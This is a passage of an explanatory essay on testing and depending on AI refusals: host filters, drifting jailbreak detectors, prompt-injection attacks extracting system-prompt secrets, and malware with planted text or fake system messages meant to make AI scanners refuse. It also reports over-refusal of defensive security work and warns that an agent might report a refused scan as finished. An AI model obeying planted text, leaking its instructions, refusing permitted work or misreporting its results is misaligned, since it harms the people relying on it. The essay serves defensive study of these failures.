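Identically worded refusals are weaker evidence of a filter. *RefusalBench* found a small number of standard refusal texts and took this as a sign of one. But *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models refuse, also found formulaic refusals in some older models and suggests that cruder safety training may be the reason.

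Counting blocked attempts separately from wrong answers can change a test's conclusion. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions in stories, sent 600 puzzles to each of several models. A content filter blocked 206 attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 585 on its successor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered only 14 puzzles, but scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on them. A tester who counted blocks as wrong answers would have given it about 2% and concluded that the update had made the model much worse at solving the puzzles. In a jailbreak test, counting the filter's blocks as the model's own refusals would make the model itself look almost perfectly safe.

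With separate counts, the tester can calculate the success rate among attempts that reached the model. In the opening example of a new filter, that rate is still 60%, which shows that the weights haven't changed. But real filters don't block at random. If a filter removes mostly crude attempts, the rest will be better on average, and their success rate can rise while the weights stay the same.

Some filters don't identify the text that triggered them. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which models received up to 1,024 encyclopedia passages at once. Two hosts, Z.ai and Moonshot, rejected the largest prompts with an error that referred to the whole prompt. The researchers isolated individual triggers for Moonshot's filter in 105 requests by repeatedly splitting the prompt and testing the parts. The filter occasionally let a forbidden prompt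 through, so they accepted a block after one try but counted a prompt as allowed only after it passed three times in a row. If a filter misses a trigger one time in eight, and each try is independent, it will miss three times in a row in about one of 500 cases.

### The same model on another host

With an open model, a tester can also compare copies on different hosts. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes a case where this would help. Young and Moody used five language models to sort 6,675 harmful prompts into requests for working code and requests for information. One was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' computers. OpenInference, the company hosting the model, returned an "access forbidden" error for 123 of the prompts, even though the model only had to label them.

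The errors came back every time Young and Moody retried those prompts, while a harmless message from the same account went through. They conclude that the host had put a content filter in front of the model. They are very likely right, because a refusal by the model would normally arrive as text. The other 6,552 prompts support this conclusion better than the harmless message does, since they had the same instructions around them and the model labelled them all.

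The filter blocked 115 of the 520 harmful requests in one well-known collection (22%), but only eight of the other 6,155 prompts, most of which asked for malicious code. It may have screened for kinds of harm other than malicious code, or it may have recognised requests that researchers have been copying for years.

Young and Moody do not report testing the 123 prompts on another copy of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download the weights, so a tester could run the prompts without the host's filter. If the downloaded copy labelled all of them, the filter alone would explain the original refusals. If it declined some, the model would have refused those even without the filter. The tester should also give both copies some harmless tasks, because hosts sometimes compress a model's weights or add their own instructions, and either can change its behaviour.

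If researchers had used this host to test how often gpt-oss-120b refuses those 520 requests, and had counted errors as refusals, they would have recorded 115 refusals the model never made. If the host later removed the filter, the model would appear less safe even though its weights hadn't changed. Young and Moody expect the number of blocked prompts to change as hosts revise their filters.

Filters can also interfere with the judge. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the judge model refused to classify 0.5% of the replies. That share is small, but it could grow if the company that provides the judge tightened its safeguards during a study.

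### A detector that stayed the same

A defence can also get worse without any update, because attackers change what they send. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a small Llama model on one month of data from early 2023 to detect jailbreak prompts, then left it unchanged. With the detector set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. With the false-alarm rate set to 1%, it missed 2.5% in the last month.

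The detector was fixed, so the prompts must have caused the decline. But the dates of many of those prompts are partly simulated. The data contain about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from the collection by Shen and colleagues and have real dates. The other 3,000 or so are repeated draws from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the prompts that worked. Piet and colleagues had no record of how often people used each prompt, so they drew ten for each day. Each draw was equally likely to favour prompts with many votes or prompts gaining votes quickly. The exact size of the rise to 5.5% therefore depends on how well votes reflect use.

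Each week, Piet and colleagues had the detector label the new prompts, then retrained it on all the labels so far. Over the whole period, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, at the same false alarm rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining with human labels did no better.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to label most of this week's correctly. It worked less well when the detector started with only a week of human-labelled data. The detector also missed most attacks of an entirely new kind. Piet and colleagues tested optimised strings from two attack programs absent from the data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught only 14% from one program and 10% from the other.

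For such attacks, they built a second system that checks what a prompt does instead of how it reads. When a reply seems harmful, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time. If the new replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the prompt as a reusable jailbreak. It caught 79% and 51% of the same successful attacks, though it raised more false alarms than the detector.

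An outdated detector can also distort the jailbreak success rate that a company calculates from its logs. The detector will miss some of the newest attempts, which may be the most likely to succeed, so the calculated rate could fall while the real one rises. To guard against this, people have to label a random sample of all the traffic, including prompts that the detector classified as harmless.

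## What follows for people who depend on refusals

A company that relies on a model to refuse harmful requests depends on behavior that the model's developer can change without asking. The developer may not know that the company relies on it. A security team whose scanner works only if the model keeps answering has the same problem, as does a site owner who plants text to make the model stop. A stricter filter may help the company and the site owner but prevent the security team from scanning some files.

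### Staying on an old snapshot

A company that builds an application on someone else's model can put off a change by asking for a frozen snapshot instead of an alias, which the model's developer can switch to a new version when it chooses. The snapshot's weights stay the same, so last month's test results still apply, and the company decides when to move.

The delay gives attackers longer to work on a fixed target, and public jailbreaks for it pile up. The UK AI Security Institute's experts broke the older of two models in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. An old snapshot may also have been poorly protected from the start, as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was. The developer can still change the filters in front of the frozen weights, and will probably withdraw the snapshot at some point. A builder who has put off testing until then will have to rush it.

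Before moving to a new version, it is best to run the same panel of requests on the old and new versions inside the application, with its own system prompt, tools and settings. A model that refuses well in isolation may behave differently when given a company's instructions. The builder should keep the old version available for a while after the move, in case real users find something the panel missed. A smaller monthly test makes sense even when the builder isn't changing versions, because the filters can change at any time.

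### Checks outside the model

Builders can also design their systems to limit the damage when a refusal stops working. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a US government test in which four popular chatbots refused at first, but investigators got an attack plan from each in under 12 hours.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared ways of protecting three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's system prompt. An attacking program sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds. It scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.3 for each secret, 0.1 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the system prompt. It then rewrote the five most successful prompts and mixed in approaches it had rarely tried. The attacker and chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety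 filters off.

| Defence | First round with a score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's text with fixed patterns and a second model | 39 |
| Rules against disclosure in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| A stated ranking of the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter in the application's code | None in 500 rounds |
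| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |

In tests by Deep and colleagues, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, had no leaks. The paper gives the number of attacks as 15,000, but it describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. An attacker may be able to persuade a model to do something, but the filter's text search works the same way whatever has been done to the model.

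The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter blocked replies that contained pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring program counted only such replies as leaks. A reply that spelled out the token letter by letter or encoded it could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing and which they recommend by name in the paper.

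The task was also narrow, because a company knows its own secrets exactly and a program can search for them. Nobody can list every harmful answer in advance, so a filter for harmful advice has to judge what a reply means, and Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat most of the filters they tested. For harmful advice, the experiment therefore supports putting a check outside the model but doesn't show that the check will withstand attacks. Limiting what the application can do is more dependable. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping passwords out of prompts, so that the chatbot has none to reveal, and leaving sensitive operations to separate software.

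Layers of weak defences still helped. When Deep and colleagues removed the output filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but no reply scored above 0.1, which is too low for a reply that includes even one secret.

The experiment also shows that a test before a migration may need to run for more than 100 rounds. In the first 25 rounds, the defence with rules at both ends of the prompt leaked in 0.4% of attacks, and the worst leak scored 0.05. By round 277, the worst score was 0.95. Deep and colleagues warn against trusting tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds, but even a 100-round test would have missed the collapse of their two best prompt-based defences.

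In a separate comparison with no added defence and the normal safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 each disclosed all three secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to disclose all three in one reply. Each model attacked itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a worse attacker. Switching between these models would have changed how long the secrets stayed hidden, but all three models eventually disclosed them.

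A model's refusals can also depend on who the user claims to be. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports on a test of 134 models by Tech Against Terrorism. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response in just under 2% of cases, while users who said they were safety researchers got one in 16.9%. Anyone can make either claim, so an application meant to give specialists more than it gives the public should verify who they are through its own login system.

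### When a scanner gets no answer

Security analysts need models to read malicious code without refusing. Attackers have tried several ways to provoke a refusal with planted text, including the technique that ESET named GuardBreaker. If a scanner records "nothing found" whenever the model returns nothing, a refusal lets the file through.

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), who works for the software security company JFrog, gave several models one malicious file containing such text. Cohen ran the models as people normally use them, in chatbots, through APIs, in a programming agent and on a local computer. Claude's filter blocked the analysis every time. Gemini identified the malware in its chatbot, but a filter blocked the response through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and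 the hidden code.

This is better evidence that planted text can stop a scan than the single Fable 5 refusal that somebody posted on social media. But Cohen doesn't report testing the same file without the planted text, so Claude's filter may have reacted to the malware itself. Cohen also expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters.

In the blocked cases, Cohen could see the model begin to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced the answer with a refusal. Anthropic tells programmers to discard the partial output of a blocked reply. That is sensible for a chatbot's users, but an analyst who sees part of a warning about a file still has good reason to inspect the file.

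Cohen mainly advises treating a refusal as a null result and sending the file to another kind of check, such as conventional code analysis, a sandbox (a sealed-off computer where the file can run safely) or human review. The file in the test had plenty of warning signs that could be detected without a language model. It belonged to a package that supposedly held only type definitions (descriptions of data for programmers) but ran a program during installation, and the planted text was another warning sign.

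ESET similarly advises that no single language model should have sole authority to declare code safe, that companies should compare several models and involve human experts, and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's AI work, told Help Net Security that some of the other layers may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model. ESET sells products of this kind, but companies can follow its advice about missing answers cheaply and without buying anything.

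### Too many refusals or a badly built scanner

When a scan ends in a refusal, some people blame developers for training models to refuse too readily, and others blame whoever built the scanner.

Campbell and colleagues provide the main evidence for the first view. The three models refused the student defenders more often when their requests included words such as "exploit". The models also refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off a computer's weak points) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about reading logs. Campbell and colleagues call this *defensive refusal bias* and argue that it favours attackers, who can choose models without safety training.

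The models date from 2024, and the refusal counts include vague answers, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Students also wrote the requests for different tasks, so requests with alarming words may have asked for more sensitive help, which would explain part of the difference.

The models also refused more often when students said that they were authorised. The refusal rate was 50% for conversations that had both such a statement and an alarming word, although the published figures imply that there were only about ten of these. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the statement, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Their description suggests that they retried only the refused requests. If so, the rate could not have risen, because the requests that had been answered were not tested again.

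This can be consistent with the terrorism test, even though claiming to be a researcher helped there, because the two studies made different comparisons. Tech Against Terrorism compared self-declared researchers with self-declared terrorists, and its requests were harmful. Campbell and colleagues compared defenders who explained themselves with defenders who didn't. Stating a purpose could easily work better than claiming to be a terrorist and still work worse than giving no explanation.

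An analysis that Schneier quotes, however, describes the planted text as a trick against "naive" systems that consult a language model first. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* says the trick is unlikely to work widely, because dedicated scanners are probably better configured. It says the greater risk is to a programmer who casually asks a chatbot whether a package is safe.

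Attackers can also defeat a scan without triggering a safety refusal. ESET mentions a package that repeated one sentence tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can read at once. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) tested seven models on 100 malicious scripts and found that very large files hid malicious code better than misleading comments did. SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac malware with 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI tool abort or refuse its analysis. Even a model that never refused anything might stop because of such a message. According to TechRadar's *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts*, the researchers advise defenders to treat every sample as hostile input and isolate their AI tools.

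The scanner's design matters more for whether malware gets through. A scanner that treats no answer as a sign that a file is safe is flawed whichever model it uses, and its builder can fix that without waiting for a model update. But better design doesn't make over-refusal harmless. Marking a file as untrusted data may help a model ignore text planted in it, but Cohen found that Claude's filter reacted no matter how the file was supplied.

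Every refusal also creates work for someone. If a scanner reads 10,000 files a day and the model refuses 1% of them, people or slower tools have to check 100 more files, or 1,000 if it refuses 10%. An attacker could put weapons text into many harmless files to fill the queue of files to check. Refusals may cause more trouble for an automated agent than for a person, because a person can reword a refused question, while an agent might carry on and report the job as finished. Campbell and colleagues warn of this but tested only conversations with people.

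### Sending refused requests to another model

Some applications now respond to a refusal by trying another model. Anthropic lets programmers name up to three fallback models, which its API tries in order when a classifier blocks a request. Programmers can also leave the choice to Anthropic's default routing, which depends on the category of the block. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routes for each model, and it can change them as its recommendations change. An application that uses the default can therefore start to behave differently even though none of its models has changed. Programmers can prevent this by naming the fallback models, which they can also test beforehand.

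The behaviour that matters is then that of the whole chain. Let *a*₁ be the chance that the first model answers a harmful request, *b* the chance that its classifier blocks the request, and *a*₂ the chance that the second model answers a request that the first one's classifier has blocked. The chance that the user gets an answer is

*a*₁ + *b* × *a*₂

In a hypothetical example, a classifier blocks 90% of harmful requests to the first model, and the model itself declines 9% in ordinary text and answers 1%. Only a block by the classifier triggers the fallback to a second model, which answers 10% of the requests it receives. Together, the two models answer 1% + (90% × 10%) = 10% of harmful requests, ten times the rate measured by testing the first model alone.

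The extra answers may be less dangerous. Anthropic says it sets safeguards according to what each model can do, so a less capable model may be allowed to handle a request that a stronger one should not. Some categories have no recommended fallback, and by default the refusal stands.

A chain of fallback models also helps analysts against comments planted to trigger refusals, but a scanner may still get no answer. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, and this is most likely when many files trigger refusals at once. An agent that makes further model calls from inside its tools needs a separate fallback setting for those calls. Monitoring software that watches for errors will miss these refusals because the API returns them as successful responses. Anthropic recommends recording every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and raising an alert when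 the gap between the two counts grows.

### Planted triggers as a temporary defence

Anyone who plants a refusal trigger as a defence should expect it to fail without warning, as Anthropic's test string for Claude did. It may never have worked on most visitors' models. In Cohen's test, the text coincided with a block in every Claude set-up but did not stop three other companies' models.

A site owner should test the trigger at each major model release and on a schedule in between, in the products visitors are likely to use. Each test should include a copy of the page without the trigger for comparison. If the owner tests every 30 days and the trigger is equally likely to fail on any day, the page will have been unprotected for 15 days on average by the time the owner finds out. The owner should also check whether the visitor still gets an answer after the refusal, because the software may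 pass the page to a fallback model.

A trigger should never be the only protection. Pages that must stay private need a login, and limits on how many pages a visitor can fetch will slow down a scraper whatever model it uses. Planted text may also stop an AI tool from translating the page for a legitimate reader, and if the text mentions weapons, a security scanner that follows Cohen's advice could flag the page as an attack.

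### A release check with two limits

A release check is a test a new version must pass before a builder moves users to it. It needs one limit for harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests that get an answer) and another for over-refusal, because a service can do badly on both. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that, in the company's own benchmark, the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden biological risk.

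Suppose a company tests its chemistry tutoring service by sending 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, once each, through the complete application. It decides beforehand that the upper end of the margin of error (a one-sided 95% limit) must be below 3% for harmful compliance and below 8% for over-refusal.

| Set-up | Harmful requests answered | Upper limit | Harmless requests refused | Upper limit | Result |
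|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 6 (1.2%) | 2.4% | 15 (3.0%) | 4.6% | Pass |
| New version | 2 (0.4%) | 1.3% | 45 (9.0%) | 11.4% | Fail: refuses too much |
| New version with a fallback model | 14 (2.8%) | 4.3% | 20 (4.0%) | 5.8% | Fail: answers too much |
| The same, with a separate check on the answers | 5 (1.0%) | 2.1% | 22 (4.4%) | 6.2% | Pass |

With only the first limit, the company would have released the new version without a fallback model and frustrated many of its students. Adding the fallback fixed the refusals but let through more harmful answers. The measured rate was 2.8%, but the true rate could well be above 3%. A small panel increases this uncertainty. With 100 harmful requests, the upper confidence limit would be about 3% even if the service answered none of them.

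When the company tries several set-ups until one passes, that one may pass by luck, so the company should test it again on requests it hasn't used. It should add an adaptive attack with a fixed budget, because an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt can still succeed by trying many times. It should also retest the separate check on answers, since a detector that nobody updates tends to miss more as attackers change what they send. Finally, the company should read the failures. If all five harmful answers in the last row were about explosives, it should fix that before the release, even though the total is within the limit.
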